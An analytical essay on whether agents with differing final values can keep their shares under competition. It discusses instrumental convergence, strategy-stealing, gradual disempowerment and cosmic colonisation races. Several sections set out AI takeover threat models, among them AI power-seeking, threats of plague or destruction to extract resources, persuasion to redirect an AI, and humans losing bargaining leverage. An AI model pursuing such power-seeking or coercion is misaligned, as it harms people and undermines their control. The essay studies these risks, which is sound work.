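# Competing for resources while keeping final values intact

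## The argument and its five premises

Competition decides who holds resources. Over a long enough time it may also decide what the holders care about, because agents whose goals slow their growth end up with a smaller share of them. (An agent here is anything that pursues goals over time: a person, a family line, a firm, a state, a machine.) Since at least the 1990s, some economists and philosophers who write about the far future have worried that this process would leave only agents that care about competing. Others reply that it need not, because more resources help with almost any goal. Agents with very different goals therefore have the same reason to gather resources first, and they may be able to compete equally well while they do it. They can later spend those resources on what they care about. This strategy is called accumulate-then-spend here.

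Three bakers on one street illustrate the terms. Ines wants to sail round the world when she is sixty. Tom wants to leave the town a library. Ruth wants to play the piano, and she shuts her shop at noon to do it. Sailing, the library and the piano are final values (some writers say terminal values), which the bakers want for their own sake. Money and ovens are instrumental values, which they want as a means to something else. The bakers compete because customers on the street spend only so much on bread, so one shop's gain is partly another's loss. Ines and Tom put every spare hour back into their businesses, and Ruth does not. Her takings may well grow, but her share of all the bread sold on the street shrinks.

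This is selection, in which one type grows faster than another and so makes up more of the total. Selection works against Ruth, but it doesn't favor either Ines or Tom over the other, because they run identical shops even though they want quite different things.

The biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for selection: individuals differ, they pass on their characteristics, and the variants spread at different rates. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) applies these conditions well beyond biology. Final values meet the first two, because they differ and people pass some of them on. Anyone who hopes that a variety of values can survive competition therefore has to show that agents with different final values spread at the same rate or nearly the same rate.

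Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, models the spread of values with the replicator equation, a standard tool of evolutionary game theory:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (fᵢ − f̄)

Here xᵢ is group i's share of the population, fᵢ is its growth rate, and f̄ is the population's average growth rate, weighted by share. A group gains share only while it grows faster than the average. In one of Crawford's worked cases, a group starts at 1% of the population with a growth rate of 1.5, a rival starts at 0.2% with a rate of 1.8, and everyone else has a rate of 1. The first group climbs to just over 20% and then declines, even though its own rate stays the same, because the rival's growth raises the average above 1.5. If every group has the same rate, the bracket is zero and the shares don't change.

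### The fear

The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this worry in detail in "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004). He imagined a population of digital minds that can copy and alter themselves, under competition that nobody controls. In one scenario, the minds hand over more and more of their mental work to specialised modules, until no conscious being remains to benefit from the output. In the other, conscious minds remain but do nothing except work. Humour, art, play and conversation use up resources, and they may have lasted among humans partly because they once brought enough benefit to make up for this, for instance by advertising the health and wit of people who could spare the resources. Nothing guarantees that they will keep doing so. An agent that still devotes resources to them has fewer left for copying itself, so its kind loses share to agents that devote everything to growth.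 Bostrom concluded that, under certain conditions, the only remedy would be to control evolution globally.

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi calls the general case an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. He thinks something similar has happened before. Farming fed more people from the same land than hunting and gathering did, so farmers tended to win fights over territory, and foragers had to move away, die or take up farming. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than the foragers they replaced. Assadi distinguishes two ways competition could shape a lasting future. It could fix everyone's practices in place, or it could change what the actors want, so that even a later generation free to choose would choose differently.

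### The reply

Defenders of accumulate-then-spend mostly contest the claim about wants. Their case needs five premises.

1. Common means: more resources serve almost any final value that concerns the later future.
2. Equal ability: agents can see this, and can carry out the most competitive strategy whatever their final values.
3. Deferral: an agent can realise its value as well later as now.
4. Fidelity: the value survives the period of accumulation, at negligible cost.
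5. An end to the contest: at some point spending no longer costs an agent its holdings.

If all five premises hold, selection does not favor some final values over others, and each value's share at the end of the contest is the same as at the start.

Common means and equal ability make the growth rates equal in the replicator equation, because they give agents with different values the same reason to grow and the same success at it. The remaining premises ensure that an equal share is worth having. Ruth can keep pace with Ines by putting off the piano until she is sixty, but this is worthwhile only if playing at sixty is as good to her as playing at thirty (deferral) and she still wants to play by then (fidelity). She must also be able to start playing without losing her shop to a rival. Otherwise she will never play, and she will behave exactly like an agent that wants growth for its own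 sake.

In Assadi's farming case, a band of foragers that took up farming could hold its land and might keep its gods and songs, but it gave up its way of life. It could never return to foraging later without losing land to the farmers next door. The premises of deferral and an end to the contest therefore both failed, even though a band could copy the winning strategy well enough.

The conclusion is also limited to shares, so a value that nobody holds at the start has no share at the end, and a cruel value with a large following keeps its large share. The AI researcher Paul Christiano used similar reasoning in 2013 to argue for the stronger claim that the future will probably be good. Crawford objects that the people who care most about the long run include religious and political fanatics, who have just as much reason to gather influence. This objection counts against Christiano's optimism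 but not against the five premises. If anything, it relies on them, since a fanatic is a clear example of someone with unusual final values who can compete.

### Why resources serve almost any goal

The case for common means comes largely from attempts to predict how artificial intelligences with unknown goals would behave. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) described tendencies that he expected in any sufficiently advanced system "unless explicitly counteracted". According to the transcript of his talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), such systems would tend to acquire resources because space, time, free energy and matter help with almost all goals. His example is a robot built to play chess, which could play more chess with more matter and energy even though its goal mentions neither.

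Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, turned the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some instrumental values raise an agent's chance of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His argument about resources depends on mature technology, with which an agent can convert matter and energy into nearly anything, including living beings, computation, spare copies and defences. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use the rest of the cosmos, building computers elsewhere to work out how best to arrange the planet and putting up ever stronger defences around it.

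Bostrom's clearest case, though, is an agent without rivals. He grants that expansion may not be worthwhile for agents that can't expand easily, or for those competing with others of similar power. A late starter may find that others have already taken everything within reach. He adds that rivalry complicates the reasons for acquiring resources in ways that nobody fully understands. This matters here because the argument is about agents with rivals. Common means is safest as a claim about what an agent could do with resources once it had them, not about whether trying to get them is worthwhile.

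Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, examines the thesis formally. He models an agent as moving through a decision tree, a branching diagram of choices and chance events that ends in outcomes. Because the agent's goals are unknown, he assigns values to the outcomes at random, then asks whether most such assignments would make it rational to take the branch that offers more power. He concludes that the thesis contains at least an element of truth, but he also proves that one cannot always rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. The thesis is more predictive when an agent has a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power.

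Ordinary contests are seldom so lopsided. A state may have to choose between more land and more computing power, or between allies and weapons, and its final values may determine which is worth more to it. In such cases, no single strategy is the most competitive for everybody. A second limitation concerns deferral. The agents in Tarsney's model value only outcomes at the end of the tree, so the model leaves out everyone who cares what life is like along the way, unless one describes the outcomes so that they include the route.

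In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) finds a gap in Bostrom's thesis, because an agent may not pursue resources even if they would help it reach its goals. Thorstad has plenty of uses for money, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow, even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Agents have several goals and do not usually sacrifice all the others for the one that resources would serve.

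Thorstad's target is the claim that AI systems will seek power to a degree that is catastrophic for humanity. The defender of accumulate-then-spend needs to show only that agents with any final value can gather resources, not that most of them will. Thorstad's point still has some force, because an agent keeps its share only if it actually accumulates as effectively as its most ruthless competitor, and some agents that could do so may not. Someone who refuses to rob banks has what the philosopher Robert Nozick called a side constraint, a limit on what one may do whatever one's goals are, and loses ground whenever a rival robs a bank and keeps the money. The inference from common means to equal ability works best for agents that treat everything except their final value as a tool.

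Omohundro offers some support for equal ability through a different argument. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and burn fuel, and a rival can profit from the confusion. Markets and evolution both put such agents at a disadvantage, which pushes agents towards greater rationality. The disadvantage in this example comes from the inconsistency of the preferences, so a consistent liking for Chicago would be just as safe as a consistent liking for Memphis. However, Omohundro notes that this pressure acts only on weaknesses that competitors currently exploit.

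### Possible agents and likely agents

Equal ability also requires that a highly skilled agent can have unusual goals. If intelligence led every mind to the same final values, there would be no variety for competition to preserve or destroy. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which an agent can use to count grains of sand as readily as to cure diseases. He allows a few exceptions, such as a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long.

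The orthogonality thesis is about logical possibility. Bostrom says in a footnote that the thesis does not mean it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligent agent an arbitrary goal, or one that respects human beings. So the thesis implies that a supremely able competitor that wants to fill the world with music could exist, but it gives no reason to expect one. The process that creates agents (evolution, education, commercial software development) may produce some combinations of ability and goal far more often than others, and this determines which agents are competing at the start. Accumulate-then-spend can preserve a value only if someone who holds it is also good at competing, and how often that happens is an empirical question.

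### Why animals and organisations do not work this way

Nothing in the living world seems to follow this strategy. Animals do not multiply in order to use the resources they gain for something else. Companies that prize growth tend to outgrow companies that prize craftsmanship. If an agent could easily compete well whatever its values, we would expect to have seen examples.

Christiano's answer in 2013 was that competitors so far have lacked two abilities. The first is long-range planning. Animals act on short-range drives and habits rather than reasoning back from a distant outcome to the steps that lead there. With no planners for natural selection to act on, the only creatures that multiplied and gathered resources were those whose drives led them to do so directly. Christiano casually observes something similar in human organisations. Those that value expansion for its own sake expand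 aggressively, while those that value something else find it hard to decide to expand as a means to it without compromising their values.

The other missing ability is copying values faithfully. Parents cannot pass their values to their children intact, and each generation arrives with a fresh set. A charitable foundation has to hire from the general population to outlive its founder, so over the decades its working values slide back towards that population's. Selection can act only on what passes reliably from one generation to the next, and long-term purposes have not been passed on that reliably.

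Christiano inferred that if agents could plan far ahead and shape their successors directly, selection would no longer favour some values over others, except that it would favour patience. Assadi, who takes the fear more seriously, gives reasons why advanced AI systems might be able to shape their successors in this way: they could use digital error correction to store values without loss, they need not age or die, and their operators might reset any system whose goals had drifted.

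This explanation fits the record well. Accepting it also means accepting that equal ability and fidelity have failed to hold for nearly every competitor so far, which leaves the argument without a clear historical success. The record of evolution to date is only weak evidence against the argument, and cannot count in its favour, because the agents the argument describes did not exist.

### A strict and a weak conclusion

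If the premises hold exactly, growth rates do not depend on final values, and shares stay fixed however long the contest runs. Few people would defend the premises as exactly true, because waiting and guarding one's values both require some sacrifice. A more defensible version is that selection on final values is too weak to matter before the contest ends.

The two versions differ in how they depend on time. Suppose two groups grow exponentially and their rates differ by a small amount d per year. After T years, the ratio of their shares has changed by a factor of e^(dT). For example, suppose the groups start level, but one group's values slow its growth by a tenth of a percentage point per year. If that handicap stays constant, the slower group has about 47.5% of the total after a century, 27% after a thousand years, and roughly one part in 22,000 after ten thousand years.

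*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) says that anyone who dismisses natural selection as negligible must argue either that it will not occur or that its intensity will be low, and the same applies here. According to the paper, low intensity requires slow adaptation, few different agents and little competition. The weak conclusion requires none of these. It can hold even among many fast-adapting rivals in fierce competition, as long as d × T stays small, where d is the yearly disadvantage of holding one value rather than another and T is the number of years before spending is safe. Defending it therefore requires estimates of both. The strict conclusion requires no estimate of T, because if d is exactly zero, the contest can last forever without changing anyone's share.

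## Whether any agent can copy a rival's winning strategy

The yearly disadvantage d is zero only if agents compete equally well whatever they value. One reason to think they can is that they can copy each other. If Ines finds that opening at five in the morning brings in commuters, Tom can open at five too, and the commuters don't care that he is saving for a library. People who write about the future of AI call this strategy-stealing, a term from proofs about board games. Those proofs require conditions that no real contest meets, and these conditions help show where copying fails.

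### The proof for Hex

Two players play Hex on a diamond-shaped board of hexagonal cells, taking turns to colour in one cell each. Red wins by connecting the top of the board to the bottom with an unbroken path of red cells, and Blue wins by connecting the left side to the right. Once the board is full, exactly one of them has a path, so nobody can draw. Bodwin and Grossman (2019), in *Strategy-Stealing is Non-Constructive*, credit the mathematician John Nash with the observation that the first player must have a winning strategy, meaning a plan that wins against every possible reply. The proof goes like this:

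1. Suppose that the second player has a winning strategy.
2. The first player colours any cell at random and from then on pretends to be the second player.
3. She answers each of her opponent's moves as the winning strategy prescribes. If it tells her to colour a cell she already holds, she colours any other free cell.
4. Her extra cell can only help to complete her path, so she wins.
5. Both players can't win, so the supposition is false. Since there are no draws, the winning strategy must belong to the first player.

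The proof relies on symmetry. The two players have equivalent moves and aims, so a plan that works for one works for the other. The proof also requires that an extra move never hurts. Chess breaks this condition because a player sometimes reaches a position where every legal move is worse than passing. In a game that allows draws, the argument shows only that the second player can't force a win.

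### Dividing a fixed total

In a contest over resources, many participants act at the same time and end up with shares rather than a win or a loss. The AI researcher Jessica Taylor proved a result about such contests in *strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. Each of n players chooses an action, and the rules divide a fixed total among them, with no share below zero. The outcome may also depend on an unknown fact about the world. The game is symmetric if the rules don't depend on who the players are, so that two players who swapped actions would also swap shares.

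Suppose 99 of 100 players form a coalition against the last one. They find out how the outsider chooses its action, including the probabilities if it chooses at random, and each independently chooses the same way. The rules are the same for all 100 players, so each has the same expected share. The shares add up to one, so each player's expected share is 1/100 and the coalition's is 99/100, whatever the unknown fact turns out to be.

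Under the general theorem, a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players can secure at least (k − 1)/k of the total in expectation, for any whole number k above 1. If the opposing side is a team, the coalition splits into teams of the same size that each imitate it, and any players left over can do as they like. These teams don't have to coordinate with each other, so the coalition needs no more internal organisation than its opponents have, though it does need to know their strategy.

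A commenter on Taylor's post pointed out that her bound cannot be improved, and that a coalition of nearly two thirds of the players may get no more than half of the total. In one example, five players each put a coin into a pot and pick red or blue, and those who picked the less common colour split the pot. Two players team up and pick different colours. If the other three all pick the same colour, the pair takes the whole pot. If they split two to one, the pair still gets half. Two of the three have then copied the pair and do just as well, but the third has no partner and loses.

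Minorities have no guarantee that they can copy a winning strategy. Taylor describes a game in which the whole payoff goes to the players who chose the most common action. A majority that can coordinate secretly agrees on one of a thousand actions, chosen at random. Outsiders have to guess the action and are right about one time in a thousand, so a group with 49% of the players can end up with almost nothing. A small group cannot copy a strategy that depends on being large, although a large group can copy a small one by dividing into smaller groups.

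This matters for accumulate-then-spend, whose defenders hope that every value, including rare ones, will keep its share. Under Taylor's theorem, holders of a common value are protected against smaller rivals, but holders of a rare value depend on the others competing separately or choosing to leave them alone.

### From players to values

Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, applied Taylor's result to AI systems whose goals differ from those of humans. Suppose such systems control 1% of the world's resources and humans control the remaining 99%. If the humans divide into 99 groups, each as good at acquiring influence as the AI systems, then by symmetry each group should end up with as much influence as the AI systems. Together, humans would then have 99% of the influence over the future.

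The argument requires what Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption, that a group of humans can match whatever an equally large group of AI systems does. The assumption concerns flexible influence, his term for resources or power that one can decide how to use later. The influence has to be flexible because humans do not yet know what they want in the long run, whereas an AI system might know from the start that it wants paperclips.

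Copying works best for strategies that make money. An AI that serves humans can make the same investments as its rival and pay the profits into a different account, and Christiano thinks most ways of gathering resources are similar. Other strategies depend on the user's values. Someone who works mainly with people who share her values benefits when there are many of them, so a rival with rarer values can't benefit as much. A parliament might have obscure rules that happen to help one party's programme, and the other party would gain nothing by using the same manoeuvres. Christiano suggests that people might still match such strategies as a group by keeping the option of setting up a parliament with neutral rules, but he is unsure whether this would work.

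Taylor also points out that actions in her game mean the same thing for everyone, but in the real world the best way to gain resources depends on where an agent is and what it already has. A landlocked group can't copy a neighbour that grows rich from its harbour. It can copy the general habit of exploiting whatever its own position offers, but Taylor leaves open how to extract such a habit from another agent's behaviour.

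Copying also takes time. Taylor's players all act at once, but an agent that waits to see what works before copying it acts after its rival. If a small group can win with one surprise attack, nobody gets a chance to copy it. Defenders of the assumption can reply that it requires only that an equally good strategy exist, so the larger group could have found the same attack first. But to use it, the larger group would have to know that it had an enemy and be willing to strike first.

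### Goals that are easier to compete for

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. In a comment on Christiano's essay, Lukas Finnveden sorts most of them into three groups. In the first, flexible influence is easier to gather in pursuit of some goals than others. In the second, the total is not fixed, although Taylor's theorem requires it to be. In the third, people give up some long-term influence for other things they want, such as comfort now or avoiding acts they consider wrong.

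Agents with simple goals may find it easier to compete. Two agents that want as many paperclips as possible can pool their resources without much discussion and check on each other by counting paperclips. Two people who want humanity to flourish may disagree about what flourishing is, and each may worry that the other will misuse the pooled resources. Christiano expects that even groups with diverse preferences will eventually reach efficient agreements, because otherwise some change would be better for everyone. Wei Dai replied that coordination could remain hard even in the long run, particularly across cosmic distances.

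An AI that serves humans may also be handicapped by having to keep them alive, if only so that they can work out what they want and tell it. A rival that cares only about paperclips can threaten to release a plague or wreck the ecosystems that people rely on. Christiano notes that the rival could instead be the more vulnerable side, since machines rely on complicated infrastructure that may be easier to disrupt than an ecosystem. As an extreme measure, people could go into cold storage until the danger had passed. He thinks this would be workable, though most people would hate it.

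A rival can also exploit this dependence through persuasion. If an AI's goal is to do whatever Ruth wants, a rival can redirect the AI's resources by changing Ruth's mind, which may be easier than attacking her or the AI. She could protect herself by cutting off contact with the world, but she wants to talk to people. More generally, some values are easier to argue for than others, and the easiest to argue for aren't necessarily the best. An agent that nobody can talk out of its goal doesn't have this weakness.

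These handicaps depend on values in different ways. Human fragility handicaps anyone whose plans require live humans, whether those plans are kind or cruel. A digital mind with humane values could escape this handicap, at least in its own case. The difficulty of agreeing on a complicated goal would remain even if every competitor were digital.

### Institutions that no longer need people

Companies and governments also gather resources, but perhaps not for the people who set them up. It may be easier to build an effective institution around something measurable, such as profit, than around what its founders cared about. If so, measurable goals have an advantage whether or not anyone holds them as final values. Christiano was not very worried about this in 2019. A firm with 10,000 employees may be much more capable than any individual, but it passes most of its influence on to people through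 wages and dividends. Bureaucracies can seem detached from what any individual wants, but he thinks they are bad at acquiring resources and defending themselves.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give a reason to think this reassurance depends on human labour. Economies and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because both need human work and thought to function. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. If AI systems replaced most workers, most income would no longer go to workers, and firms would have less reason to make what workers want. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would need its citizens less and so have less incentive to represent them.

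Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive this process. A firm that insisted on close human supervision would make decisions more slowly than rivals that did not, and might lose its business to them. No AI system has to seek power for this to happen. People could become richer in absolute terms, through share ownership or public payments, while the part of the economy that responds to their wishes shrank towards nothing. Money from a richer economy could also fund changes in law and culture that made the shift harder to reverse.

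They argue from incentives and do not measure how far the process has gone. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If that progress continues, though, copying still leaves a problem for the equal ability premise. A firm's owners can copy a rival's decision to let machines run everything, and the firm will keep its market share, but the owners may then hold that share in name only.

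Defenders of accumulate-then-spend could answer that AI systems with the right goals would hand the resources back. That answer depends on whether people can give AI systems those goals and make sure the systems keep them. Christiano himself considers failure to do this the most important kind of failure.

### Threats and recklessness

In Taylor's games, the players compete for a total amount of resources that nobody can reduce, but real agents can destroy resources. This allows strategies that work differently for large and small groups.

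Suppose agents with 1% of the world's resources threaten to destroy everything unless they receive half. If the others believe the threat, they have to choose between half and nothing. The majority could copy the strategy by threatening to destroy everything unless the minority gives up its 1%, but it would be risking 99% of the resources to gain 1%, so its threat is much harder to believe. The majority would do better to become known for never giving in, which would make threats against it pointless. Finnveden calls the outcomes of such threats unpredictable. That seems right, because they depend on who can commit to a course of action first and who believes whom.

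Final values affect the outcome too. An agent that sees little difference between an empty universe and one full of other people's projects loses little by carrying out its threat, while an agent that regards extinction as the worst possible outcome has strong reason to give in. When Wei Dai pointed out that some people might want to destroy everyone, for instance to end suffering, Christiano agreed that people who want a barren universe have an advantage.

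A group can also gain from recklessness without anyone making a threat. Suppose a risky technology would double a group's resources but has a 10% chance of killing everybody. A group that has 1% of the total and counts only its own expected share will take the risk, because a 90% chance of 2% averages 1.8%. A group that already has 60% can't double its share. If the technology would raise it to 66%, a 90% chance of that averages only 59.4%, so the group declines. Avoiding extinction is a public good, meaning that everyone benefits from it whether or not they contribute. Small groups have the least reason to contribute, so they may gain resources relative to larger, more careful groups.

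Christiano did not think recklessness was a big problem, arguing that it's much easier to cause extinction deliberately than by accident. This may be true, but it makes deliberate threats look worse. It also doesn't help the careful group in the example, which loses ground every time its reckless neighbour takes the risk and survives.

### Strategies that people can't understand

Wei Dai raised a different objection, which would apply even if the total were fixed and no goal had an advantage. An AI might follow a long-term strategy that humans can't observe or can't understand. Humans couldn't copy it, and neither could an AI that took only the steps its users understood.

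Research on board games supports part of this. Nash's argument proves that the first player in Hex can win, but it doesn't show how. *Playing Games with Algorithms*, a survey of the complexity of games, lists finding an efficient description of the first player's winning strategy as an open problem. Bodwin and Grossman proved that finding a winning first move is PSPACE-hard in two families of games where strategy-stealing guarantees the first player a win. This means, roughly, that no known method can find such a move in a reasonable time once the games get large.

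To prove this for games like Hex, Bodwin and Grossman started with half-finished Hex positions, where earlier work had shown that it's hard to tell who will win. They put two copies of such a position into a new symmetric game, designed so that the correct opening move reveals who would win the original position. Anyone who could find that move quickly could therefore solve the original position quickly. The result concerns the hardest cases in each family of games, and some games are easy. Still, it shows that an equally good strategy can exist without anyone being able to find it.

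Christiano replied that he imagined the humans' own AI using whatever procedure the rival had used to find its strategy, not humans watching the rival and copying its moves. If the rival discovered a good plan by searching through billions of possibilities, an equally powerful system on the human side could run the same search. On this view, it doesn't matter how hard a strategy is to find, as long as it's equally hard for both sides.

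Dai was not satisfied, because the rival's AI searches for the best way to achieve its own long-term goal, while Christiano wanted to build AI systems that serve their users' short-term preferences and leave the users in control. Such a system can't run the same search because it has no long-term goal. Dai compared this to playing chess against a superhuman opponent. A player may know that the opponent is gaining better positions, but she can't do anything about it except hand over all her decisions to an AI that plays to win.

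Christiano answered that the users' preferences would include a preference for acquiring flexible influence. Even an AI that understood nothing else about its users could look for a strategy that is useful for many long-term goals. If users expected their rivals' resources to be more useful than their own, they would want their AI to do as the rivals did. Dai complained that Christiano seemed to rely on narrow preferences when arguing that his AI systems would be safe and on much broader ones when arguing that they would be competitive.

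Christiano's reply works for people who are willing to let an AI make decisions they can't follow. They can compete as well as anyone, provided the AI really is working for them. The reply doesn't work for people who insist on understanding each major step, or who think a future they did not choose for themselves would be worth less. They care about how things are done as well as how they turn out, and this process value slows them down. An agent that does its own planning and is as capable as its rivals doesn't have this problem, whatever its final values are.

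### How good is the approximation?

Christiano accepts that the strategy-stealing assumption isn't strictly true, but he thinks it is close enough to be a useful guide. In a poll attached to the essay, 23 people estimated the probability that the assumption is "a good enough approximation that we can basically act as if it's true". Eighteen of them gave a figure below 50%, and the median was 28%. The respondents were few and self-selected, so the poll shows only that the claim is contested.

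Part of the disagreement is about what the assumption is for. Dai suggested that it makes more sense as a goal, since Christiano's list of failures is also a list of things to fix. Christiano said he had meant it as something to assume in an argument, though he would also welcome a name for the goal. A list of things to fix can be useful even if the assumption is far from true, but anyone who uses the assumption to predict that values will survive competition needs it to be nearly true already or to become so in time.

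A failure that causes a small continuing loss can eventually do more damage than one that causes a large single loss. If a successful threat cuts a group's share from 99% to 50% and nothing else changes, the group keeps 50% however long the contest lasts. But a small yearly handicap, such as having to protect fragile humans, compounds. Christiano makes a similar distinction when he says that caring less about the long term might give rivals a one-time advantage without changing the basic dynamics. Dai replies that a one-time loss could still deprive humanity of much of the future's potential value.

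The approximation that any agent can copy a rival's winning strategy looks reasonable for agents of similar ability who gather general-purpose resources and can't easily destroy each other. It looks poor where small groups can make believable threats or where one side insists on understanding its own strategy. Nobody has estimated the size of these handicaps, so it is too early to be confident that they are small enough to ignore.

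### What bargaining can fix

In 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguished two ways competition can go wrong. In one, everyone ends up worse off than they could have been. Two countries in an arms race would both rather have small arsenals and spend the savings on something else. Groups racing to settle space might burn much of what they find to arrive first, though they would all prefer to go slower. In such cases everyone has a reason to make a deal, and better technology may make deals easier to verify and enforce.

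In other contests, one side's values put it at a disadvantage, and its rival has no reason to give up the advantage. If simple slogans beat careful arguments, people who use slogans gain nothing by agreeing to a slower debate. A pure expander, which wants growth for its own sake, may not even see the resources used up in a race as a loss.

When one side threatens destruction, neither side gains if it happens, so both have a reason to reach an agreement, but the agreement may still take a lot from one of them. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, shows this with a model in which humans and AI systems divide one unit of resources. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if the talks failed. If the AI side can make failure very harmful to humans, humans may accept a peaceful and efficient deal that leaves them worse off than if the two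 sides had never met.

In this model, AI makes resources s times as productive in human hands. Humans therefore need only a 1/s share of them to be as well off as before AI, which is 10% if s is 10. Suppose the AI side doesn't care about humans and no longer needs them. Mohseni proves that a deal can then leave humans better off than before AI, and still be better for the AI side than no deal, only if humans could destroy more than 1/s of what the AI side could produce with all the resources. He assumes that destroying that share becomes harder as AI grows more capable, because a fixed amount of damage is then a smaller part of a larger output.

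When a rival has no reason to bargain, Carlsmith thinks the usual remedy is to prevent agents with the advantaged values from arising, or stop them from growing powerful enough to matter. Someone would then need the power to decide which values may compete and to enforce that decision over a very long time. He finds this frightening too, since whoever held that power could use it to impose a tyranny or stop all further growth and learning.

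## A colonisation race against agents that want only growth

Carlsmith's main example of a rival that nobody can bargain with is the pure expander, an agent that wants only growth. Any other agent that gathers resources has to stop eventually if it is going to use them, but a pure expander doesn't. If any final value gives its holders an advantage in a contest over resources, this one should, so it is a hard test for accumulate-then-spend. Writers usually set the contest in space, where there is much to win and the distances make rules hard to enforce.

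### Eudaimonians and Locusts

In 2012 the researcher Carl Shulman imagined two neighbouring civilisations that start to settle an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich and happy lives. The Locusts care only about spreading as fast as they can, and they create little happiness, or even misery. If the Locusts were certain to take nearly everything, most of the universe would go to waste whatever anyone did. But an even split without waste would be half as good as if the Eudaimonians were alone.

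Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive as the Locusts, because they can spread at close to top speed until they reach the most distant galaxies within range, and only then start using resources to make people happy.

The plan's disadvantage in the race depends on how much the extra purpose adds to a spacecraft. The fastest way to settle the universe seems to be Von Neumann probes, machines that land near a star, build copies of themselves from local material and send the copies on. Both sides' probes need an AI to run the mission, star charts and a library of technology, which might come to many exabytes of data (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). A Eudaimonian probe also needs instructions to switch to making happy lives when the race is over. Shulman suggests these might add one part in a billion to the data. The instructions might just be to obey orders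 sent later.

The instructions would make up only a small part of the probe's mass. If engines, shielding and factories outweigh them a thousand to one, the instructions might slow the probe by about one part in a trillion. Over ten billion light years, the Eudaimonians would fall 0.01 light years behind the Locusts and arrive about four days later. Uneven gaps between stars, collisions with meteorites and radiation from exploding stars would matter far more. Shulman expects error-correcting codes to keep the instructions intact through all the copying.

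### Why the size of the universe matters

A lag of one part in a trillion still grows with distance. Suppose the two home worlds are a light years apart and the Locusts are faster by a fraction ε. On the side facing away from the Locusts, the Eudaimonians have a head start of a light years. At constant speeds, it lasts until they have travelled a distance of

D = a/ε

By then the Locusts are ahead in every direction and have closed off the Eudaimonians' territory. If the home worlds are 10 light years apart and ε is one trillionth, D is ten trillion light years.

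Nobody can travel that far in our universe, because space is expanding and distant galaxies recede too quickly for any probe to catch them. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, puts the limit at about 16 billion light years. The race therefore ends long before the lag matters, and each side gets about half. In an infinite universe that wasn't expanding, the race would go on for ever. Shulman considers a journey of a trillion trillion light years, where the lag would be a trillion light years and the head start only ten light years. The Eudaimonians would keep an enormous region, but the Locusts would have virtually everything else.

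So Shulman's argument supports the weak conclusion about accumulate-then-spend but not the strict one, because the Eudaimonians have a handicap. They keep their share only because the expansion of space ends the race in time.

The formula also shows that, with home worlds 10 light years apart, D exceeds 16 billion light years only if the handicap ε is below about one part in 1.6 billion. Shulman's estimate is well under that. But if the Locusts were 1% faster, the Eudaimonians would keep a region only about a thousand light years across, a small part of a single galaxy. Civilisations that started a billion light years apart could differ in speed by 1% without either enclosing the other. Between close neighbours, though, the result holds only for handicaps about as small as the weight of some extra instructions.

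### Burning the cosmic commons

A larger handicap could come from fuel, because racers may use up the resources they are racing for. The economist Robin Hanson modelled this danger in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). In his model, useful resources lie in "oases" such as stars, with almost empty space between them. A seed lands at an oasis, grows a colony there and eventually sends out more seeds. Nobody can enforce property rights in an empty oasis, so the first seed to land gets it. Colonists differ in what they value, and the race has gone on long enough for selection to work.

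Let N be the number of seeds that a colony launches and A the number it must launch for one to survive the journey. Each colony then has G = N/A successors. If seeds travel a distance x in each generation and a generation takes time T, the colonists at the very front are those whose strategy gives

the largest x/T for which G ≥ 1

At the front, G is exactly 1, so on average only one of the seeds a colony launches survives to found another colony. If two survived, the colony could launch earlier or aim further, lose more seeds on the way, and still found one new colony. Its descendants would then pull ahead of the old front and form a new one, so colonists at the front turn all their growth into speed.

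They will also spend heavily on seeds that are harder to destroy. Suppose the risk is the same for every light year travelled, and a colony must launch a trillion seeds for one to arrive. Halving the risk per light year reduces the number needed to a million, and halving it again reduces it to a thousand. The first improvement therefore justifies using up to a million times as many resources per seed.

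Hanson compares the result to a wildfire, which burns the kindling and leaves slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Colonists at the front want resources that support rapid growth and may have no use for much of a star's light or mass, which takes too long to exploit. A slower wave of colonists with different preferences could follow and use what the first wave left. If both waves started from the same place and the second moved at less than 79% of the first wave's speed, it would reach less than half the volume, since 0.79 cubed is about 0.49.

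Ten years later, Hanson's *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008) described how such colonists might live a million years from now. "Hardscrapple" means tough and without luxuries. Colonists at the front devote almost no resources to anything that doesn't speed them up, and those who fall behind take ever riskier gambles to catch up. Hanson gave his combined assumptions at least a 5% chance of fitting at least 5% of our descendants, so he meant the scenario as a baseline rather than a confident forecast.

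A line of colonists can stay competitive for a long time while diverting a tiny fraction of the resources at oases far behind the front. The settlers who stay at an oasis can develop it and then fill the empty ones nearby. Hanson assumes that they can also drive off anyone who comes later. If colonists did nothing but race, the regions far behind the front would instead contain only wrecked seeds, deserted colonies and resources nobody had wanted.

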